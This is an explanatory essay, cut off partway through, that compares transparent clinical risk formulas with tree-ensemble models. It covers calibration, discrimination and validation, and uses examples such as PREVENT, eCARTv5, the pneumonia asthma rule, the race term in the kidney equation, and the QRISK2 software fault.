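# Accuracy and interpretability in clinical risk prediction: when a transparent formula is preferred to a tree ensemble

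## Risk formulas, tree ensembles and how their accuracy is measured

Clinical risk prediction estimates the chance that a patient will die, have a stroke, develop sepsis or meet some other outcome within a stated time. Doctors use these estimates to decide who should take a preventive drug, who needs closer monitoring overnight and who should reconsider an operation. The inputs are mostly tabular data, such as age, diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results, that fit in the columns of a spreadsheet. For data like these, hospitals, guideline bodies and device makers commonly choose between two kinds of model. A risk formula is a fixed equation that turns a few measurements into a probability. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds. The ensemble is sometimes slightly more accurate, but it is much harder to interpret.

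Guidelines for preventing heart disease use formulas, and the current American one is PREVENT, a set of equations from the American Heart Association. Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, derived them from 25 data sets covering about 3.3 million adults. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) makes PREVENT the starting point for deciding who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs. MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, publishes the full equations and the guideline's categories, in which a ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke below 3% is low and 10% or more is high.

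Some hospital wards use ensembles such as eCARTv5, an early warning score for adults who may be about to get much worse. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, built it from 97 variables to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and the US Food and Drug Administration cleared it based on their results. The software recalculates the score whenever a new observation is added to the patient's record. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is an alternative that a nurse can work out without a computer. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared such scores across 362,926 patient encounters and ranked eCART first, but NEWS did better than the two other AI scores, so a hospital can't learn much about a score's performance from the AI label alone.

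### A formula worked through

Most risk formulas come from logistic regression, a method that works with log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a risk of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Because log-odds can take any value, a formula can add up contributions from many measurements and never produce a risk below 0% or above 100%. Here is an invented example:

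log-odds = −6.0 + 0.06 × age + 0.9 (if diabetic) + 0.02 × (systolic pressure − 120)

For example, a diabetic patient aged 60 with a systolic pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure readings) of 140 gets 3.6 for age, 0.9 for diabetes and 0.4 for pressure. Adding the constant of −6.0 gives a score of −1.1. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), where e is about 2.718, converts the score back to a probability, in this case a 25% risk. Without diabetes, the same patient would score −2.0, a 12% risk.

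Each coefficient means the same thing for every patient. Diabetes adds 0.9 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5, whether the patient is 40 or 80. The change in percentage points varies. For a 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 120, diabetes raises the risk only from about 3% to about 6%, because the odds being multiplied are small.

In traditional logistic regression, a researcher uses subject knowledge to choose the variables and must specify any curves or interactions between variables. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, distinguish classical statistics from machine learning by whether the researcher makes these choices. A computer then finds the coefficients that make the outcomes in the training data most probable. Cox regression applies the same kind of sum to the time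 until an event. Its coefficients raise or lower the rate at which events occur, and a baseline figure converts the result into the probability of an event by a given date.

### From one tree to hundreds

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. An algorithm builds it by trying many possible questions, such as whether the patient is over 65, and keeping the one that best separates patients who had the event from those who did not. It repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups until the groups are small or the tree reaches a set depth. The prediction at the end of each branch is the average outcome of the training patients in that group. If the data show that diabetes matters more in younger people, a question about diabetes will tend to appear on the younger branch without anyone having to specify this in advance.

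A small tree is very easy to read, and usually not very accurate. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, give an example from outside medicine, a tree that predicts household income from survey answers. Four sentences explain its predictions completely. On data that played no part in building it, the tree accounts for 28% of the variation in income. An ensemble of 500 trees, each up to six questions deep, accounts for 55%, and it takes 32,000 sentences to write out. (That survey had 15,000 variables to search. Clinical data sets usually offer far fewer, which leaves an ensemble less to find.)

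The two main ways to combine trees are random forests and gradient boosting. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the patients, normally with only a few randomly chosen variables available at each question, and averages the results. A single tree can change a lot when a few patients are added or removed, but the average of several hundred different trees is steadier. Gradient boosting, the method used in eCARTv5, builds its trees in sequence. The algorithm starts from a constant, computes how far off the prediction is for each training patient, fits a small tree to those errors and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction. It then fits the next tree to the errors that remain.

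A toy boosted model with three trees illustrates how boosting affects readability. It uses the same measurements as the invented formula and starts from log-odds of −2.0.

- Tree 1: for a patient aged 65 or over, add 0.6. For a younger patient, add 0.2 with diabetes and subtract 0.5 without.
- Tree 2: for a systolic pressure of 135 or over, add 0.5 with diabetes and 0.1 without. For a lower pressure, subtract 0.3.
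- Tree 3: for a patient aged 50 or over, add 0.2. For a younger patient, subtract 0.4.

For the 60-year-old diabetic patient with a blood pressure of 140, the trees add 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, which bring the total to −1.1 and the risk to 25%, the same as before. Anyone can trace this calculation by hand. With 500 trees it would take longer, but each step would be just as simple.

The overall effect of a variable is harder to see in a tree ensemble than in a formula. In the formula, diabetes always adds 0.9. In the three trees, it adds 1.1 for a 60-year-old with a pressure of 140, 0.7 for a 60-year-old with a pressure of 120, 0.4 for a 70-year-old with a pressure of 140, and nothing for a 70-year-old with a pressure of 120. These three small trees sort patients into only eleven groups, so it is easy to list every group and its prediction. Hundreds of deeper trees over 97 variables distinguish more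 kinds of patient than anyone could list, so a doctor cannot get a short answer about how diabetes affects risk in general. An earlier random forest version of eCART, which appears in *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection*, combined thousands of trees. Liu and colleagues quote Leo Breiman, the statistician who introduced random forests, as rating them A+ for prediction and F for interpretability.

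### Ranking patients, and getting the size of the risk right

Predicted risks can rank patients correctly and still be too high or too low, so researchers assess the ranking and the accuracy of the risk values separately.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who will have the event above those who will not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

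Suppose a model gives five patients risks of 30%, 20%, 12%, 8% and 5%, and the patients at 30% and 12% go on to have the event. There are six ways to pair a patient who had the event with one who did not. The model ranks the patient at 30% above all three patients without the event, and the patient at 12% above those at 8% and 5% but below the one at 20%. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Churpek and colleagues report a similar AUROC for eCARTv5, 0.834 in 1.77 million past admissions, compared with 0.766 for NEWS.

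Doubling every risk in the example, to 60%, 40%, 24%, 16% and 10%, doesn't change the order, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But over a large population, at most one of the two sets of risks can match how often the event happens. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match these observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event.

The change from the older American heart-risk formula, the Pooled Cohort Equations, to PREVENT is a real case of nearly this kind. The older equations overestimated ten-year risk about twofold, according to HCPLive's *2026 dyslipidemia guidelines new risk tools explained by experts*. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a digest of the guideline, reports that PREVENT has similar discrimination, meaning it ranks people by risk about equally well, but is much better calibrated, with estimates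 that tend to be 40% to 50% lower. This difference matters a great deal when a guideline recommends drugs above a set risk, and the guideline lowered its cut-offs when it adopted PREVENT. However, Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, found PREVENT significantly better on both discrimination and calibration, in data representing 172.9 million people.

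To check calibration, researchers group patients by predicted risk and compare each group's prediction with what happened. They often summarise the result as a straight line on the log-odds scale, where an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 are ideal. Churpek and colleagues report an intercept of 0.36 and a slope of 1.07 for eCARTv5 in newly admitted patients. On this line, a predicted risk of 1% corresponds to an observed rate of about 1%, and a predicted 20% to nearly 25%. This fits their description of close agreement at low scores and underprediction at high ones. The score that staff see runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage risk. Of the observations that scored 93 or more, 9.0% were followed within 24 hours by death or transfer to intensive care.

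Tree ensembles can need extra care with calibration. Trees often learn poorly when the event is rare, so Churpek and colleagues trained eCARTv5 on a sample in which half the cases had the event, far more than on any real ward. The raw risks from a model trained this way are much too high until they are corrected. The researchers also tuned the model's settings to maximise the AUROC, which does not measure calibration. The American College of Surgeons' *Bayesian Approach Improves Efficiency of NSQIP Risk Adjustment* (2026) describes a comparison of CatBoost, a boosting program, with a Bayesian statistical method on 31 surgical outcomes. Discrimination was similar on all of them, but calibration differed. Across the 15 largest models, a statistic that rises with the gap between predicted and observed counts averaged 765 for CatBoost and 125 for the Bayesian method. The purpose was to compare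 hospitals, and results might differ for a bedside model.

Hu and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, 56 of which did not report calibration. Neither measure accounts for the harm of false alarms. A third measure, net benefit, does so by subtracting false positives from true positives, with the false positives weighted by the harm they do at the risk level where a clinician would act.

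### Testing a model on other people's patients

A model nearly always scores best on the data used to build it. External validation tests the finished model on patients from places or times that were not part of its development. Churpek and colleagues developed eCARTv5 at seven hospitals in Illinois and tested it at 21 hospitals in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island. The AUROC was 0.834 on old records and 0.828 on 205,946 new admissions. In one health system, they also compared live scores with scores recomputed later from the stored records. The live scores had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.817 against 0.825. Churpek and colleagues suggest that staff may have corrected values or backdated vital signs in the meantime.

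The American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator has had a weaker test. In *The Accuracy of the NSQIP Universal Surgical Risk Calculator*, Cohen, Liu and colleagues randomly split about five million operations, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training cases. But both parts came from the same hospitals and years, so the result doesn't show how accurate the calculator would be in other hospitals or years.

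A model's accuracy can vary between health systems. When eCARTv5 was tested on old records from three systems, its AUROC ranged from 0.807 to 0.872. In the largest system, the published table shows a slightly higher AUROC for the earlier logistic regression version, eCARTv2 (0.812 against 0.807), although Churpek and colleagues write that eCARTv5 had the highest discrimination at every hospital. The accuracy of formulas and simpler models can also vary between sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the sepsis model from the records company Epic Systems did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. PREVENT was developed from American data, and Neuen, Major and colleagues have since tested it on 6.4 million people in several countries in *Multinational validation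 of the PREVENT and SCORE2 cardiovascular risk equations*.

### Readable, disclosed, fixed, explained

People who call a risk model transparent may mean any of four things. They may mean that it is interpretable, so that a person can follow its structure from the inputs to the answer. They may mean that its owner has disclosed its contents, or that it is fixed and will give the same patient the same risk next year as today. Or they may mean that the model is opaque but someone can explain an output afterwards with a separate method. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the patient's characteristics, is widely used for these post-hoc explanations. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* between logistic regression and single decision trees, which are transparent by design, and SHAP, which can be applied to any model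 after training.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A developer can freeze an ensemble, publish every tree and let anyone run it, but the reader will still face tens of thousands of rules. A regression can be secret, as the original Epic sepsis model was. Developers can update either kind of model, which matters for accuracy because a validation result applies to the version that researchers tested.

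Anyone can use the surgeons' calculator free online by entering 20 facts about a patient, but a visitor would have trouble finding out which version is running. Cohen and colleagues report that it moved from logistic regression to gradient boosting, and that the American College of Surgeons updates it periodically and has a proprietary claim to it. The College's *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions* says only that the facts go into "a statistical model", and refers readers to the College's publications for more. That page gives 4.3 million operations as the basis of the model, while the College's *About the ACS Risk Calculator* gives more than 5.0 million.

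PREVENT is hard to grasp even though it is readable, public and fixed until the Heart Association publishes a successor. The basic equation for total cardiovascular disease has 19 coefficients, with one set for women and another for men. Eight of the 19 are interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. There are twenty basic equations in all, covering two sexes, five outcomes and two time spans (ten and thirty years). Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, warn that the results "may not be intuitive" for clinicians or patients. Although every term was already public, they explained the equations after the fact by running them on hypothetical people. A woman with average measurements passes a ten-year risk of 7.5%, a threshold in the American blood pressure guideline, at 68, and an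 average man does so at 63. With diabetes and moderate kidney disease, the ages fall to 43 and 36.

A person can still learn more from reading the formula's terms than from reading an ensemble's trees. In the women's ten-year equation, as MDCalc prints it, diabetes adds 0.867 to the log-odds at age 55, and this amount falls by 0.271 with each decade of age. Diabetes therefore multiplies a woman's odds by about 3.1 at 45 and about 1.4 at 75, whatever her blood pressure or cholesterol.

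## The case for a fixed formula that anyone can inspect

Some people prefer a published formula to a tree ensemble because they think a readable model usually predicts as well as an opaque one. Others accept that it may predict slightly worse but think being able to check it is worth the loss. An accuracy comparison can refute the first view but can't settle the second, which depends on what checkers find and how much harm they prevent.

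### Rudin's claim that there is usually nothing to lose

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a leading defender of interpretable models, calls it "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability" in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her claim applies to carefully prepared tabular data whose columns have a natural meaning. On such data, she writes, there is often no significant difference in performance between boosted trees, random forests or neural networks and much simpler models such as logistic regression.

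Much of Rudin's evidence comes from outside medicine. One example is a data set on loan defaults that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition, which asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven methods on these data. A readable model that adds up several small scores had the highest AUROC, 0.806, against 0.801 for logistic regression, 0.792 for an eight-layer neural network, 0.789 for boosted trees and 0.757 for a random forest. The margins of error were between about 0.02 and 0.03, so most of these differences mean little.

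Another example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. Rudin compares it with three if-then rules that use only age, sex and the number of past offences, and reports similar error rates in data from one Florida county. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one, compared with 18% of forms with 20 entries. This matters less in a hospital where software reads the inputs from the record, although errors in the record will still reach the model.

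Rudin also argues that readability can raise accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% when the team ran them on the same fixed data. Accuracy improved more when people read the models, noticed problems in the data and corrected them. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that power engineers could comment on a logistic regression and that their comments helped the team repair the data set. A benchmark that runs every algorithm on the same fixed data can't measure this benefit.

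Rudin's 2018 paper therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. This would be informative even if Rudin were wrong about accuracy, since buyers could see the size of the accuracy gap.

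Rudin's claim gives more support to a formula that includes the necessary curves and interactions, as PREVENT does with its eight interaction terms, than to one fitted quickly with a straight line for every variable. In 2018 Rudin listed logistic regression among the simple models that usually match more complex ones. The 2025 paper counts as simple any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including additive models, which can give each variable its own curve, and decision trees that a computer has optimised as a whole. But it describes plain linear models as too simple for many problems, and Rudin knows of no healthcare model in which risk should rise in a straight line with age. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that logistic regression did worse than boosted trees at predicting which patients would return to hospital within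 30 days, with an AUROC of 0.752 against 0.784.

### Why a simple accurate model probably exists

Rudin's explanation starts from an observation by Leo Breiman, the inventor of random forests, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, but still thought that accuracy generally required complexity. Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), disagreed in a published comment. He had found that every model with between 27 and 36 variables performed the same on test data, and that a readable scorecard slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this case was an exception, but Rudin thinks such cases are the norm.

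Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the observation into a definition. Take a class of possible models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and let L(f) be the average error of model f on the training data. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin θ of the best one:

Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(best model) + θ

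The argument from this definition to a simple model has three steps.

1. In many problems, the outcome is partly a matter of chance. Two patients with identical measurements may have different fates, and no model can predict the difference. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that this noise makes complicated models overfit, which means that they memorise accidents in the training data. Analysts notice the overfitting and restrict themselves to simpler models. Among those, a relatively large share perform nearly as well as the best.
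2. Simple models can often imitate complicated ones. Suppose that every complicated model has a simple model close to it, in the sense that the two give nearly the same predictions.
3. If the Rashomon set is large, it has room for a good complicated model together with all its close neighbours. At least one of those neighbours is simple, and it is also good because it lies inside the set.

Semenova and colleagues give an example with 100,000 possible models, of which 1% are nearly as good as the best. If the simple models are a random sample of the whole, 526 of them are enough for a 99% chance that at least one is that good. If only 0.1% of the models are that good, 5,156 are needed. Semenova and colleagues describe the random sample as artificial, because nobody chooses simple models that way. Real simple models resemble one another, and having a few hundred that all miss the same interaction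 would be no better than having one.

The argument shows that a simple, accurate model is likely under certain conditions, some of which are hard to check. The main theorem assumes that at least one simple model is nearly as good as the best complicated one on the whole population, not just on the training data. Semenova and colleagues say that nobody can verify this. They suggest an indirect sign, which Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) present as a rule of thumb in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. If several kinds of algorithm give similar results on the same data, the Rashomon set is probably large. The rule is sensible, but following it means fitting the ensemble before concluding that it is unnecessary. Rudin and colleagues recommend working in that order.

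The theorem limits how far the best simple model's training error can exceed the true error of the best complicated model. The limit is the chosen margin plus an allowance for sampling error. When each error counts as 0 or 1, this allowance is √(ln(1/ε)/(2n)), where n is the number of patients and ε is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With the 9,847 training patients in the pneumonia study described below and ε at 5%, the allowance is about 1.2 percentage points. Differences that people argue over in clinical prediction are often no bigger than this.

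The theory does not set the margin θ, so choosing it requires a judgement about patients as well as statistics. A margin of one percentage point may be trivial for a leaflet on healthy eating but serious for a sepsis alarm.

Finding the best short rule list or points score can also be computationally hard. Rudin and colleagues report that newer algorithms can list all the good small trees or scores for most reasonably sized problems within minutes. They add that CART, the standard tree-building method from 1984, rarely finds a tree in this group of good models, called the Rashomon set. A hospital that gets a poor tree from an older method therefore has not shown that it needs an ensemble.

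Models with the same overall accuracy can still give individual patients different predictions and rely on different variables. In the FICO data, the boosted trees relied most on an outside credit rating, while logistic regression relied most on the share of available credit that people were using, a variable the additive model hardly used. This helps the case for formulas, because developers with many equally accurate models to choose from can pick one that agrees with medical knowledge without losing accuracy. It also weakens the case, because the chosen model's coefficients describe only that model and do not show which variables matter in the disease.

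Finally, the argument depends on noise, and some problems have little of it. Rudin and colleagues name readmission and mortality as healthcare outcomes noisy enough for simple models to do well, but make exceptions for tasks such as finding lesions in images. If a complicated rule determines the outcome with almost no randomness, the Rashomon set can be tiny and a simple model may fail badly.

### The pneumonia models

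The best-known medical argument for readable models comes from the 1990s, when researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to know which patients with pneumonia could safely stay at home. Home treatment would be cheaper and more comfortable for people with mild disease. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. They built eight models, including a logistic regression, a neural network and a set of learned if-then rules, on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

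To suit the decision, Cooper and colleagues had each model pick the patients it rated most likely to survive, then measured its error as the share of those patients who died. When each model picked 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those chosen died. When the models picked anywhere from 10% to 60%, their eight error rates were always within one percentage point of each other. The researchers estimated that a study would need about 450,000 patients, on average, to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and one of the other models. The comparison slightly favoured logistic regression, because its developers had used all 14,199 patients, including the test cases, when they first screened the variables.

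The models differed much more in size. The neural network had about 600 weights and used all 46 clinical variables. The smallest logistic model had nine variables and ten numbers, so a doctor could calculate a patient's risk on paper. Cooper and colleagues noted that it was difficult to see what a trained neural network had learned, or to give it medical expertise missing from the data.

In the 2015 paper, Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original study, and his co-authors recall a clearer advantage for the neural networks. On one pneumonia data set, the neural networks had an AUROC of 0.86, well above logistic regression's 0.77. On the other, the set of 14,199 patients, the gap was about 0.02. The study team nevertheless chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on patients.

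*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a program that generated a large number of rules for pneumonia patients, such as one that predicted low risk for those under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood. A second program then chose a subset, with a penalty for labelling a patient who later died as low risk. When that penalty was 30 times the penalty for the opposite mistake, the chosen rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk. Of these, 15 died, a rate of about 1%, which the doctors on the project considered acceptable. According to Caruana and colleagues, the first program also learned from one of the pneumonia data sets that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

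Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death described the data correctly. Patients with asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a lecture that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The models predicted the risk of death for patients who received the usual hospital care. If a hospital had used those predictions to decide whom to admit, it might have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that had made their risk look low.

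Both papers from the 1990s state the assumption that failed here. Cooper and colleagues write that their method assumes a patient who is very likely to survive in hospital would also be very likely to survive at home. The database covered only people in hospital, so no accuracy test on it could show where the assumption failed. A model that rated patients with asthma as low risk would score well on the held-out data, because the patients with asthma in that data had also gone to intensive care. The error was found only because someone with medical knowledge read the rule and found it absurd.

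The team could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural network, for example by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without those patients. They rejected the network because they didn't know what else was wrong with it. Caruana and colleagues suggest it might have made a similar error about pregnancy, since pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive more intensive treatment. Logistic regression had also wrongly learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct that by changing one weight from negative to zero or to a positive number.

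This is strong evidence that reading a model can catch an error that testing misses, though the evidence on some related points is weaker. The asthma rule doesn't appear in either of the 1990s papers, so the story depends on Caruana's later accounts. Nobody examined the neural network to confirm that it had learned the pattern, but Caruana and colleagues reasonably infer that it had because simpler models did.

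The AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk of death. The rule program had produced no rules about either condition, so reading its rules would not have revealed the problem. The researchers recognised it only about two decades later, when they fitted a readable additive model to the data. A readable model can miss dangerous patterns in the data, and finding none in one model does not show that another is free of them.

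Editing a weight also has limits. The right weight for asthma can't be estimated from the data, because they include almost no patients with asthma who went without intensive treatment. Setting the weight to zero removes the direct effect, but the inputs also included wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are common in people with asthma and could still lower the predicted risk for these patients. A doctor who corrects a formula this way replaces an estimate from data with a judgement, and the corrected formula needs to be tested again.

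The pneumonia team's decision most clearly illustrates the claim that being able to check a model justifies some loss of accuracy. Biostatisticians had told Breiman that doctors, given a choice between accuracy and interpretability, would "go for interpretability".

### What an audit of a formula involves

An audit of a formula consists of several checks, most of which need only a calculator. The invented formula from the previous section can illustrate them:

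log-odds = −6.0 + 0.06 × age + 0.9 (if diabetic) + 0.02 × (systolic pressure − 120)

The auditor checks whether each coefficient has the sign that medical knowledge predicts and a plausible size. Here diabetes and age both raise the risk, as expected, and ten extra years of age multiply the odds by about 1.8. A negative coefficient for diabetes would be a warning, as the asthma rule was. It wouldn't prove a mistake, because a coefficient describes a variable's effect when the others stay the same, and it can change when someone adds or removes a related variable.

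A doctor can see from the list of inputs what a formula leaves out. This formula has no term for smoking, so a doctor would know to raise the estimate for a heavy smoker. Rudin makes the same point about COMPAS, which leaves out how serious the current crime is, so a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it.

An auditor can test the formula with extreme values. The 60-year-old diabetic patient in the worked example had a risk of 25%. If that patient's systolic pressure falls from 140 to 60, which usually means a medical emergency, the formula gives a risk of 6%. It uses a straight line for blood pressure, so lower pressure always reduces the calculated risk. The auditor can see this problem in the equation without calculating any patient's risk, and can ask for a curve or a stated lower limit. Typing errors can also produce extreme values. If someone enters 14 instead of 140, the calculated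 risk falls to less than 3%, so the software should reject the entry.

After a revision, a reader can compare a formula's old and new coefficients to see which ones changed. Retraining a tree ensemble usually changes nearly all of its trees, even if its predictions barely move, so a reader who compares the old and new trees learns little about what is different for patients.

An auditor can check the hospital's software by calculating several patients' risks by hand and entering the same patients' data into the program. If the results differ, either the program or the hand calculation is wrong.

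Some of these checks don't need an interpretable model. Anyone who can run an ensemble can try extreme patients on it, and anyone with a published copy can compare its answers with those of the hospital's software. Disclosure matters more than simplicity here, and a secret regression could not be checked in these ways. Reading the signs of the coefficients and seeing the consequences of a straight line do require a model that a person can follow. Trying cases on an ensemble with 97 inputs also covers only a tiny part of what it can do, so a pattern like the asthma rule could survive in a combination that nobody tried. Rudin and colleagues write that "understandable models have understandable flaws". Rudin rejects post-hoc explanation as a substitute, arguing that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would make the opaque model unnecessary.

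### The race term in kidney-function equations

Doctors estimate how well the kidneys work from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. This estimate, called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), is roughly how much blood the kidneys filter in a minute. It describes the patient's current kidney function rather than the risk of a future event, but it also comes from a fixed formula, and PREVENT uses it as an input.

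The standard American equation from 2009, CKD-EPI, multiplied its estimate of kidney function by 1.159 if the patient was Black. An equation from 1999 had a similar factor. The developers included the factor because Black participants in their studies had, on average, higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function. Critics objected that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology, and that a higher estimate could delay care. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) listed the equation among clinical tools that adjusted for race.

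The effect of the race term is easy to work out. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation gives an eGFR of 18.6 if he is not Black and 21.5 if he is. In the United States, a patient can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once the eGFR is 20 or below, so the same blood test result would qualify this man only if he is not Black.

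In September 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new version without race, which gives 19.7 for both men. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) developed it and compared its accuracy with the 2009 equation's in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. The 2009 equation overestimated kidney function in Black participants by a median of 3.7 units. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 units in Black participants and overestimates it by 3.9 in everyone else, up from 0.5. Removing race made the estimates somewhat less accurate for most patients, in return for treating people with the same blood test alike.

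This case supports the argument for formulas well. The disputed assumption was a single number, anyone could calculate its effect on a patient in a minute, and people could compare the new equation without it to the old one. With an ensemble that included race among its inputs, they could have seen only that it used race somewhere. But the race factor had been in print since 1999, and it took more than twenty years and a wider public argument about racism in medicine before the professional societies dropped it.

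### The UK liver Transplant Benefit Score

Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, has used the Transplant Benefit Score to allocate many of the livers from deceased donors. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. It predicts each patient's survival over the next five years with this liver and without it, then subtracts the second prediction from the first. The patient with the largest difference is offered the liver first.

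Outsiders criticised the score for putting younger patients at a disadvantage, an effect that Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) found in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*. This happens partly because the score counts only the first five years of survival. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live 4.7 of the next five years with a transplant and 2.5 without one, while a 65-year-old would live 4.2 years with it and 1.2 without. The liver goes to the older patient, who gains 3.0 years compared with the younger patient's 2.2, even though the younger patient might live for decades after the fifth year.

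Narayanan, Wang and colleagues (2024) made similar criticisms in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* They also objected to how the score ranked patients with liver cancer. These patients' predicted survival without a transplant was so high that they appeared to gain little from one, so the score seldom put them first.

Researchers could make these criticisms because public information about the score let them work through its logic and test the effect of age. The unfairness that critics saw comes from subtracting one prediction from the other and stopping the count at five years. Age can have a sensible coefficient in both predictions, so a person who checked the coefficients one at a time could approve them all. Someone had to run different kinds of patient through the whole calculation and ask whether the resulting order was right.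 The same test would have worked on an ensemble that its owner let outsiders run.

### The QRISK2 fault in general-practice software

British general practitioners used QRISK2 to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Since 2014, the national guideline has advised them to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, when the risk is 10% or more. The formula was public, its developers released the code, and anyone could use the calculator online.

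In May 2016, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices in Britain, announced a fault in the version of the calculator inside SystmOne, a records system made by TPP. About a third of practices in England used SystmOne. Since 2009, the fault had made some patients' risk look too high and others' look too low. Some people may therefore have taken statins they didn't need, and others may have gone without statins they qualified for under the guideline. Practices had to find the affected patients and review their treatment.

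The published formula was correct, but the software that applied it contained a mistake of the kind that is easiest to check for in the audit. Any practice could have checked by entering a few of its patients into the public website and comparing the results with those from its own software. For about seven years, either nobody did this or nobody followed up the differences. Doctors had reason to assume that the company had tested its program, and a patient given a risk of 12% instead of 8% had no way to notice.

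The pneumonia team found the asthma rule because doctors were reading the rules to help decide whether to start a trial. No one had a similar job checking the calculator in SystmOne. A public formula makes such a check easy, but a health service still has to assign it to someone and repeat it whenever the software changes. Developers can help by publishing test patients with the correct answers, including some with missing data and some with values near the treatment threshold. A software company or a regulator could then run the whole set after each update.

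## The case for the most accurate validated model

The QRISK2 formula was correct, so a practice could find the fault in SystmOne only by comparing the program's answers with the right ones. Some philosophers and doctors also rely on testing to choose a risk model. They think a hospital should choose the model that has predicted most accurately in tests on patients like its own, and that being able to follow the model's reasoning matters less.

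### London's argument from medical practice

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known case for using the most accurate validated model in a 2019 essay in the Hastings Center Report. London was writing mainly about deep learning, which uses large neural networks, but the argument applies equally to tree ensembles. It starts with why people want explanations from experts. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will hold because engineers have good mathematical models of loads and materials. The explanation lets other people check the decision and hold the engineer responsible for avoidable mistakes. Critics of opaque models expect the same of medicine, but London thinks medicine has rarely been able to provide it. The argument has four premises.

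1. Doctors have long used treatments that worked before anyone knew why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain.
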